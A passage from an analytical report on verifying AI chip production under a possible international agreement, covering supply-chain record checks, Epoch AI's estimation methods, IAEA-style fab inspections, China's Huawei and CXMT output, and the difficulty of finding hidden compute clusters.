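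Baker points out that small margins of error can add up to a large one. If five successive stages could each lose 1 percent without triggering an investigation, almost 5 percent could disappear in total, or about 9,800 chips in the worked example.

### When two counts are independent

A second count is useful only if a cheat would have trouble falsifying it to match the first. If a packager copies the number of dies from the fab's delivery note, the two records will always agree, even though only the fab has counted the dies. Under the IAEA's reporting codes, a nuclear plant has to record whether it measured a batch itself or accepted a figure from another plant's label.

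Different companies usually have an incentive to keep their own counts, because a buyer does not want to pay for goods that never arrived. In the worked example, records from the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung are valuable because both companies are in South Korea and have no obvious reason to help a Taiwanese plant hide its output.

When TSMC also packages the chips, a monitor can't check the logic die count against another company's figures, because TSMC reports both the dies shipped and the dies received. The monitor would have to rely on HBM deliveries or its own inspectors. If Samsung made an entire AI chip, only the numbers from an outside test company or server builder would be independent.

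Having separate companies keep the records is also not enough if their government is the suspect. According to Patel and colleagues, the Chinese memory maker CXMT is preparing to have outside packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu stack its HBM, a job that the Korean and American memory makers do themselves. That would add a record between memory wafers and finished stacks. The extra record could help reveal theft by one of the companies, but the Chinese government could order all of them to report false figures. Huawei is also trying to bring logic, memory and packaging under its own control, which would leave fewer separate records even without government pressure.

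Two companies in different countries can still collude, particularly if they work for the same customer. Nvidia's packagers and testers all depend on its orders. This hardly matters to an export control agency that trusts Nvidia, but a rival government would probably want at least one count from a company or inspector outside Nvidia's influence.

### Epoch AI's calculation in reverse

Epoch AI starts from the number of chips that companies sold and works back to the components they must have used. For logic dies, the formula is

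wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

In the worked example, each wafer has 60 candidate dies, enough for 30 chips. Dividing the 199,500 chips sold by 30 × 0.70 × 0.95 gives the original 10,000 wafers. But an outsider would not know that the die yield was 70 percent. The same sales would imply about 8,200 wafers at a yield of 85 percent, or 14,000 at 50 percent.

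Epoch AI calculates the number of packaging wafers by dividing the number of chips by the number of packages that fit on a wafer and by the packaging yield. It calculates the cost of HBM by multiplying the number of chips by the memory in each one and the price per gigabyte, then dividing by the packaging yield.

The number of chips is an estimate too. Companies usually publish revenue for a whole business segment, so Epoch AI has to assume prices and a mix of products. It estimates the number of unsold chips by dividing the value of inventory on the balance sheet by the cost of making a chip. When Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s in April 2025, this method gave 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched separate reports. The estimate is less certain for Nvidia's total inventory of $21.4 billion in January 2026, because Nvidia does not publish what share is AI chips and Epoch AI has to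 assume 70 to 80 percent.

Epoch AI estimates the combined uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. It repeats the calculation many times, each time choosing a random value for each price, yield and delay from a plausible range, and reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. It draws the values independently, so if it had overestimated several yields for the same reason, the true uncertainty would be wider than the published range.

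Some of the ranges are already very wide. Epoch AI estimates that Google's suppliers shipped 131,000 TPU v6e chips in the first quarter of 2026, with a range of 29,000 to 229,000. In about 5 percent of its simulations for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced, which is impossible.

Epoch AI's larger totals roughly agree with other analysts' estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google in 2025, the figures are 81,000 and 96,000, although JP Morgan's may include chips for other companies. Epoch AI also compares its estimates of AMD's and Google's market shares with those from the trade site SemiWiki, but agreement there is weaker evidence because SemiWiki is one of the sources for the packaging capacity that Epoch AI uses to calculate those shares.

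The difference for Nvidia is less than 3 percent, but those 5,000 wafers would be enough for 80,000 Blackwell-sized chips.

Errors of this size matter much less for large gaps and trends. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, so Huawei is far behind in either case. Spending on AI chip components rose from $3.2 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $17.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and it would still have grown several times over if either figure were off by 10 percent.

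Epoch AI's method can also detect a very large diversion. Epoch AI could not assign $2.65 billion of the HBM from the last quarter of 2024. It attributes $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of this to Samsung's reported shipment of 7 million stacks to China, assuming that most of the stacks held 16 gigabytes and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte. That leaves around $1 billion or more without a specific explanation, enough to buy at least another 4 million stacks at the same prices. Some of this may be memory for other customers, unsold stock or an error in the estimate.

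The results also arrive too late to stop a shipment. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI needed Nvidia's January 2026 balance sheet and AMD's results for the following quarter. By then, many of the chips could already have been running in a data centre.

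## What inspectors would do inside a plant

Inspectors at a plant could get production figures months before the accounts are published and check them against the goods. Most of their tools would come from nuclear arms control.

### The tools

The operator first declares what the plant makes, how much of it, and with which machines. Baker argues that even a false declaration is useful, because a liar has to supply details that other evidence can contradict. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a lot of barite to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration.

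Inspectors then compare the building with its declared floor plan. The IAEA does this during and after construction, sometimes with equipment that can detect altered rooms or hidden underground ones. At a fab, a secret production room would need its own power, gas lines and filtered air, which are easiest to spot before the walls are closed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the floor area and the number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips a fab could make.

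Some inspectors might work at the plant permanently. This is already normal in private industry. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector on site, as Scher and colleagues point out.

Cameras and seals reduce the number of visits. If the seal on a storeroom is intact and the camera shows that nobody has been inside, the last count is still valid. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. At a chip plant, seals would suit the warehouse and the store for rejected dies but would be of little use on the production floor, where wafers move all day.

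Baker suggests putting instruments on the production machines or their power supply to record how much the plant makes. Inspectors would have to install and seal the instruments themselves, because readings from a counter the operator controls would be no more reliable than the operator's own declarations.

### Gate monitoring at Votkinsk

The best-known case of monitoring at a factory gate comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna in Utah. About 30 inspectors watched each site around the clock. They never went inside, but the treaty let them weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and X-ray some of them.

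Votkinsk still made missiles that the treaty allowed, so the Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan to see which kind was in each rail car. The two governments agreed on the equipment and procedures in December 1989, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. But in March 1990 they disagreed over whether the machine was ready, and an intercontinental missile left the plant during the dispute (Lifflander 2015). According to the Federation of American Scientists, technical and operational changes that addressed Soviet concerns settled the matter that month, almost two years after the treaty took effect.

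Gate monitoring worked at Votkinsk because a missile is too large to leave unnoticed. Finished wafers are 30 centimetres across and usually travel in carriers of 25, so monitoring a fab's gate would also be manageable. TSMC's 290,000 wafers a month from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes would fill about 390 carriers a day across all the plants involved. But a packaged chip fits in a pocket, so inspectors at a packaging or test plant would have to screen every worker at the end of every shift.

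The United States and Russia left gate monitoring out of their 2010 treaty, New START, reportedly because it had been expensive and not very useful. It also could not help detect the most serious violation of the INF Treaty, because Russia developed the banned missile after the 13 years of factory inspections had ended. The United States accused Russia of the violation about five years after development began.

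### What IAEA inspectors do

The IAEA typically inspects nuclear material inside facilities every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon, and adds visits at random times. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. A full inventory of a large plant can take ten people one to two weeks. The agency carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, and its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

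According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. That is a strong record, but it may be partly because states had an easier route. Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s by using undeclared facilities.

Two features of the IAEA's routine would not suit chip plants. The inventory is yearly, which would be far too slow, and nuclear plants tend to shut down while inspectors take it. At $17,500 a wafer, stopping all of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines for one day would cost about $170 million, more than the IAEA spent on verification in all of 2022. Baker's cost estimates assume that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and Baker warns that costs could be much higher if they can't.

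### Baker's regime for fabs

Baker adapted these methods into a hypothetical regime for AI chips. The aim was to show that reliable verification could rest mainly on methods with a successful history, and Baker says explicitly that it is not a policy proposal. For declared fabs, it pairs each way of cheating with one or more checks:

| Way of cheating | Checks |
|---|---|
| Reporting too little output | Instruments on the machines or power supply; records of materials bought; gate monitoring |
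| Running undeclared machines | Searches for machines; floor plan checks; purchase records; gate monitoring of parts coming in |
| Leaving out or altering required chip features | Close examination of a random sample of chips |

Wasil and colleagues would take some of those samples partway through production, when inspectors can still see features that later layers cover.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to hide and use many chips, including checks at data centres and elsewhere. Baker thinks some of these layers could each detect a violation at least 90 percent of the time. Two layers that each detected 90 percent of violations would together detect 99 percent if they failed independently. But several layers would fail together if a government turned the inspectors away or the operator falsified records that those layers relied on. Baker's historical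 evidence also comes mostly from missiles, which are much larger than chips, and nuclear material, which gives off radiation.

The number of inspectors would depend mainly on whether they staffed the gates. Two resident inspectors at each of 40 plants would total 80 people. A team of 30 at each plant's gate, as at Votkinsk, would total 1,200.

### How many items to check

Inspectors cannot examine every wafer or chip, so they would choose some at random. If a share f of a large batch is false, the number of checks needed for a probability c of finding at least one false item is

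n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

For a 95 percent probability and a small f, this is roughly 3 divided by f. The IAEA aims for a probability of 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive nuclear material.

| Falsified share | False chips in a batch of 200,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 200 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 20 | About 30,000 |

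At ten minutes a check, finding fraud that affects 1 percent of chips would take 300 checks, or 50 hours of work. Finding fraud that affects 0.01 percent would take 30,000 checks, or 5,000 hours. The size of the batch hardly changes these numbers until the sample becomes a large part of it. For 20 false chips among 200,000, the exact number is about 28,000 checks.

The formula assumes that each check is independent. At a fab, a cheat would probably mislabel whole carriers, so an inspector would learn little more from 25 wafers in one carrier than from a single wafer. Inspectors should therefore take one wafer from each of many carriers. TSMC's monthly output from the two processes fills about 11,600 carriers. If 1 percent of them held AI wafers labelled as phone chips, inspectors would need to open about 300 carriers a month, or ten a day.

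If only 12 carriers a month (about 0.1 percent) were false, the same 300 checks would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one. Those 12 carriers would hold 300 wafers, enough for about 6,000 chips like those in the previous section's worked example. A cheat who did this once would probably not be caught, but one who repeated it every month would have a 98 percent chance of being caught within a year.

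The IAEA deals with this problem with two kinds of measurement. Quick, rough checks of many containers reveal large thefts from a few of them, and precise checks of a smaller random sample reveal small thefts from many. At a test plant, inspectors could weigh every box of chips and check that a random sample of chips gives correctly signed responses. Weighing would reveal an empty box, and the signed responses would reveal a box of convincing replicas.

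### Why feasibility estimates differ

Scher and Thiergart rate inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible and think governments could have this running in under a year. It would involve human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. A high rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. It mostly leaves out politics, because they assume governments feel the kind of urgency the United States felt after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They describe their assumptions as very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

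In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses. They still think countries could verify rules on AI in data centres after a few years of serious effort. But they doubt that rivals could verify each other's production of advanced chips, because the leading fabs and chip designers depend on trade secrets, and their home governments would see losing them as an economic and even a military risk.

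The two reports differ less than this suggests, and Aaron Scher is an author of both. Harack and colleagues are mainly concerned with proving that a chip contains no hidden circuits, which requires much more access than counting wafers. Inspectors would need to see the design and the manufacturing process, because nobody knows how to image a finished advanced chip completely without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical.

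The main disagreement is over checking that a fab builds agreed security features into its chips. Scher and Thiergart include this check in the inspections they rate highly. Harack and colleagues have the better argument, at least for inspectors who assume that the manufacturer is trying to deceive them.

There are good technical reasons to rate counting highly, but a year is an optimistic estimate. The verification protocol for START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was 500 pages long, and at Votkinsk the two governments argued over a single machine. Inspectors could probably start counting carriers and installing cameras within a year if the plants cooperated. Attaching instruments to production machines would take longer, because the operator would want proof that the instruments did not affect yield or record anything else. A trial at a willing fab with an older process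 would provide better evidence than either report has.

### Trade secrets and customer orders

A fab has to protect its own secrets, such as its machine settings, the order of its process steps and its yield, as well as its customers' designs and order sizes. An inspector who knew how many wafers TSMC had started for Nvidia would have a good idea of Nvidia's sales about five months in advance, and could make a lot of money trading stocks on that information. Inspectors would therefore need trading bans, and their reports could identify customers by code.

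Inspectors who counted wafers at the gate would not see the manufacturing process. But they would have to open carriers to tell AI wafers from phone wafers, and would then see the customers' designs. A sealed camera could instead compare each wafer with its registered pattern and report only whether they matched. Both sides would have to trust the camera, and the CargoScan dispute suggests that this would take some negotiation. Inspectors would also have to test any rejects that left the plant.

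Another option is to let inspectors into agreed areas only, such as the loading docks, the mask store and the store for rejects, but an operator with undeclared machines would put them somewhere else. It would be better to let inspectors enter any room at short notice, after the operator has had a chance to cover screens and sensitive equipment. Nuclear inspectors have long accepted such covers, along with measuring the outside of an object they may not look at directly. The IAEA also makes short-notice visits to uranium enrichment plants, where the centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and dangerous to spread. An operator could still use a cover to hide a violation, so inspectors would need the right to measure or count whatever was under it.

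Inspectors from a neutral body would have less reason to pass secrets to a rival government, but they might still pass them to a rival company. Few people understand a 3-nanometre fab in detail, and many of them have worked for TSMC, Samsung, Intel or their suppliers. Inspectors without that expertise could do most of the counting, and they would learn less from what they saw. The IAEA lets a government reject individual inspectors, and the same rule here would help a country keep out people it suspected of spying.

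The risk of exposing trade secrets is therefore a strong objection to letting inspectors examine designs and manufacturing methods, but a weaker objection to counting. Counts would still reveal some information about orders and yield, even if all these measures were combined.

### Who could inspect plants in Taiwan

The most important fabs are in Taiwan. Most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as its territory, so it could not easily sign a treaty led by the United States and China. Nuclear inspections in Taiwan offer a possible model for solving this problem.

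Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA in 1971, when the agency recognised the government in Beijing as China's representative. The inspections continued under an agreement that the agency, Taiwan and the United States made the same year. The IAEA treats its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental and calls the island "Taiwan, China" in its reports. The arrangement has lasted for more than half a century without settling Taiwan's status.

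Inspections alone did not stop Taiwan from secretly pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States made Taiwan stop in 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected. American pressure was at least as important as the inspectors.

A similar agreement could cover chip plants, but Beijing's interests would differ. China had strong reasons to want a Taiwan without nuclear weapons, and the inspections served that purpose without giving China any valuable technology. With chips, China would gain from learning how TSMC works and what it makes for American companies, so Taiwan would have more reason to limit what inspectors could see and report.

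American inspectors would be enough if the purpose were to enforce American export controls. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Beijing would be unlikely to accept American counts alone. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse Chinese inspectors, because Beijing could portray their visits as an exercise of its own authority. The most plausible solution is a technical body that sends inspectors from other countries and gives Washington and Beijing the same authenticated data from cameras and counters. China would have to accept less direct access in Taiwan than it might get at plants in the United States.

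The agreement's trade rules would also need to specify how they apply to Taiwan. The MIRI draft includes a presumption against selling chipmaking equipment to anyone outside a party state. That presumption could cut TSMC's main fabs off from new lithography machines unless the parties made an exception or agreed on how to classify Taiwan.

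## Production outside the monitored chain

Some AI chips would stay out of inspectors' reach even if every plant in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States cooperated. A government could refuse to join an agreement and keep making chips at known plants, or it could join and secretly build another plant. Companies had also made about 20 million AI chips before anyone began to track production.

Outsiders would have to estimate the output of the known plants, search for the secret ones and take an inventory of the old chips.

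### China's supply chain in late 2026

China is the most important country that might stay outside an agreement. SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic dies. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls it the country's only 7-nanometre-class foundry. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

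SMIC also makes chips slowly. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Low yield is a bigger handicap, and it affects large dies most. If a die of area a has yield y, a die of area A made on the same process has a yield of roughly

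y^(A/a)

Larger dies are less likely to work. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the same formula, 18 percent of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would work, and 35 percent of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950. One wafer would then supply enough working dies for about 24 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Huawei gave up performance in exchange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that, on the company's own roadmap, its 2026 chip is weaker than its best earlier one.

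CXMT, China's main HBM maker, was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that rate to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese company, makes a tenth as much as CXMT.

Recent reports suggest a slower start. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* says CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in late October 2026 that CXMT would start production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix.

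China is strong in chip packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and export controls don't cover many of the machines for thinning, cutting and bonding dies. But much less public data exists on their capacity for AI chips than on TSMC's. Epoch AI assumes in its model that memory limits production, so its forecasts of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM would be too high if packaging or logic dies ran short first.

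Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together they equal about 880,000 H100s. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Other figures vary widely. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. TrendForce cites an analysis that calls two million chips highly optimistic.

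Estimates differ even for past production. Bloomberg's sources said 600,000 910Cs would be roughly double the 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 that year. Patel and colleagues put 2025 output at 653,000.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful entry in the table. Each 950DT has four stacks, so these chips need 960,000 working stacks. CXMT's yield could be high enough for that. Based on SemiAnalysis' wafer figures, Huawei would get roughly 85,000 of the HBM wafers for 2026 chips. If each stack has eight memory dies of about 110 square millimetres, only 16 percent of the dies on those wafers would have to end up in finished chips.

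Epoch AI allows five months from HBM wafer start to finished chip, so wafers that CXMT started in late October could not become chips before about March 2027. The 2026 chips would need an earlier type of Chinese HBM. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. Either Huawei is making fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI thinks, or more of their memory is foreign. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would fall by 16 percent in units and about 14 percent in computing capacity.

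### Does memory still limit Huawei?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that HBM, and not logic, was holding Huawei back:

1. SMIC needed to give Huawei at most 20,000 wafers a month to make very large numbers of Ascend dies.
2. China would use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025.
3. CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.
4. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

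The claim that 20,000 wafers a month would give millions of dies a month is overstated, since that many wafers hold only about 1.5 million dies of the 910C's size before any losses. Even at an 18 percent yield, though, SMIC could make more than 3 million working dies a year, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at two dies each.

Their forecast for Chinese HBM, measured in number of chips, was close to Epoch AI's later one. They did not foresee the 950PR, which Huawei designed for the part of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth. The foreign stockpile also seems to have lasted longer than they expected.

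Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 therefore have no HBM, so something else must limit how many are made, possibly the supply of logic dies. SMIC's 7nm capacity is a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure includes its older processes. In November, the company said the AI chip supply chain would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

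Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take only about 4,600 wafers a month, or 8 to 10 percent of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast, assuming a 35 percent die yield and an 80 percent packaging yield. Most of the 910Cs could use dies left over from 2025. If the capacity forecast is right, Huawei could get more dies by outbidding phone makers and other AI chip designers. But if 15 companies are struggling to get wafers because SMIC has far less capacity than forecast, the supply of logic dies may already limit Huawei's production too.

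*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has admitted it cannot meet demand. Huawei has nevertheless brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. The earlier date is weak evidence that Chinese HBM has caught up, because Huawei has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will mostly use Korean memory.

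The 2025 argument still holds for Huawei's chips with HBM, the ones best suited to training large models, but no longer for Huawei's total output. If CXMT expands as planned, the argument may not hold for the HBM chips either by 2028.

### Estimating China's output from outside

Outsiders could estimate HBM production better than any other stage of China's AI chip supply chain, because few Chinese companies make HBM and it has few uses outside AI chips. Logic die production is harder to estimate, especially because Huawei is building its own fabs, which could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines.

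The best evidence of CXMT's HBM capacity would come from equipment records. CXMT cannot turn an ordinary DRAM line into an HBM line without machines that etch and fill the vertical connections through each die. Patel and colleagues say it can still buy leading machines for this from Japanese suppliers. If Japan shared the sales and service records, analysts could calculate the maximum number of HBM wafers CXMT could process. To estimate the number of stacks, they would also need the yield, since a 30 percent yield would give 50 percent more stacks than a 20 percent yield. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, so a limit based only on recent sales would be too low.

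Epoch AI estimates smuggled memory separately, using the monthly revenue of two distributors suspected of selling restricted HBM to China. It treats revenue above their normal level as smuggling and divides it by $15 per gigabyte to estimate the volume. At that price, a 24-gigabyte stack costs $360. A Shenzhen broker quoted $4,000, though that was the street price of a newer type of stack. If the distributors charged even a quarter of that, the estimate would be almost three times too high. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative.

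The 950PR has no HBM, so analysts would have to rely on Huawei's revenue, customers' orders and teardowns of finished products. Huawei reportedly expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT. A large share of cheaper 950PRs could explain the low average, but so could older contracts or revenue that arrives the following year.

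### Secret fabs

A secret fab would be hard to hide because it could not be very small. The wafers for 10,000 AI chips are less than a day's output for a normal fab, but a plant that made nothing else would still need at least one of nearly every machine used in a process with hundreds of steps. It would also need a cleanroom, ultrapure water, special gases and a large, steady supply of electricity. Its engineers would have to know the process already, and their former employers would notice if many of them left at once.

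*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates monitoring for new fabs as technologically ready, meaning that it faces no technical hurdle. It cites the cost, size and fragility of chip production as reasons countries could verify a halt.

Huawei's own fabs are a partial test of whether production outside the monitored chain can be detected. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around them. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. Analysts noticed the spending and the new cleanrooms, but the shell companies obscured who owned the plants and what they would make.

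However, Huawei was building on a large scale and had little reason to hide the buildings themselves. A government that wanted one small fab could put it inside an existing chip plant, where the power lines, gas deliveries and engineers would attract no attention. It could equip the fab with machines bought years earlier for ordinary chips. Satellite images would probably not show such a fab, so inspectors would have to find it through floor plans and machine records.

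A more distant possibility is a new manufacturing method that would not need huge fabs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks such a method is unlikely to arrive soon because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### Secret packaging and server assembly

These arguments are much weaker for packaging. At 16 chips per interposer wafer, 10,000 Blackwell-sized chips need 625 wafers, or fewer than two a day for a year. TSMC processes more than 2,000 a day. A line that small could fit inside an ordinary packaging plant, and many of its machines would need no export licence. It would still need a cleanroom, skilled staff and a supply of interposers, but it would be far easier to hide than a fab.

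Server assembly is even easier to do outside the monitored chain. The same 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a workshop could finish in 250 working days at five a day. Testing five servers at once would take 50 to 70 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses use, so a search for suspicious buildings would be very unlikely to find the workshop.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists no measures to find secret packaging or assembly plants. Monitors would instead have to protect the inputs, because a secret packaging plant cannot make the 10,000 chips without 20,000 large logic dies and 80,000 HBM stacks. That protection would fail in a country that made both components at unmonitored plants, as China may soon be able to do.

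### Chips already in circulation

Better control of new production would not reveal where existing chips are. In the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have a named owner, which leaves about 4.5 million without one.

Fewer chips have been traced to a location than to an owner. Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold about 15 percent of the total, or 3 million chips, although it looked only for large sites. Companies would presumably declare most of the others when an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could also trace many of the 4.5 million to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips.

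It is unclear whether these figures count chips or computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as numbers of chips, but the total is close to the 22 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for the whole world at the end of 2025. If the figures measure computing capacity, the number of physical chips could be quite different.

Barnett adds that smuggled chips often have no formal records, so investigators cannot trace them through invoices or payments. Barnett also notes that governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let anyone count the ones in military data centres.

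### Why hidden clusters may be the first to defeat an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens to enforcement as dangerous AI needs less computing power. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing people from using monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones.

They argue that the first two tasks stay manageable. Inspectors in a monitored data centre watch every chip, however few chips a violation takes, and can cut the power as a last resort. New chips can be tracked one by one from the fab, and governments can halt production at any fab where tracking fails. But a hidden cluster gives itself away by its size, so it becomes harder to find as it shrinks:

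| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a small building | About 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

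One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable unless someone tries to hide them, but they would not rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The limit could soon become relevant. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a task that now takes 10,000 H100s would take only 100 after about one to four years, unless the agreement also slowed research.

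### Testing the argument

Koopmanschap and Barten's argument depends on a concentrated supply chain, in which they say only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic. This still fairly describes the world market, but it leaves out China's SMIC and CXMT. If China stayed outside an agreement, Huawei's estimated 2026 output alone would be enough for 88 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Their conclusion about new chips therefore assumes that China takes part, and they acknowledge not examining how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

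Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that tracking works at any threshold also needs qualification. A record can identify one chip as well as a million, but a lower threshold means fewer chips can go missing before someone has enough to reach it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to about 23 million H100s. Losing one in 2,300 of them would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure falls to one in 230,000 for a cluster of 100, and to one in 1.4 million for the 16 in the MIRI draft. No tracking system for commercial electronics is likely to be that accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that lower thresholds make it easier to steal enough chips in transit, but they treat this as a growing drawback, not a point at which tracking fails.

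They also compare hidden clusters only with secret fabs, which are larger and easier to find. A secret packaging line might be no easier to find than a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, and it could supply new clusters every year. Whether the line could get enough dies and memory would depend on the same tracking whose accuracy is in doubt.

The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain because it rests on one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But newer chips do more computing with the same power. A Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts and equals roughly 180 H100s, so 10 megawatts would run about 15,000 H100-equivalents, not counting the power needed for cooling. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If that held for training, a site just below the limit could have about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

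New production is still easier to track than chips that companies have already sold, because a missing new chip leaves a gap in a record, while a hidden old one may never have been recorded. Barnett also expects tracking new production to be considerably easier.

Every chip made before tracking starts adds to the stock that someone may later have to find, so the ranking is not a reason to put off production monitoring, even if hidden clusters could defeat the agreement. Nvidia's 2026 output alone has about as much computing capacity as the world's entire stock at the end of 2025.
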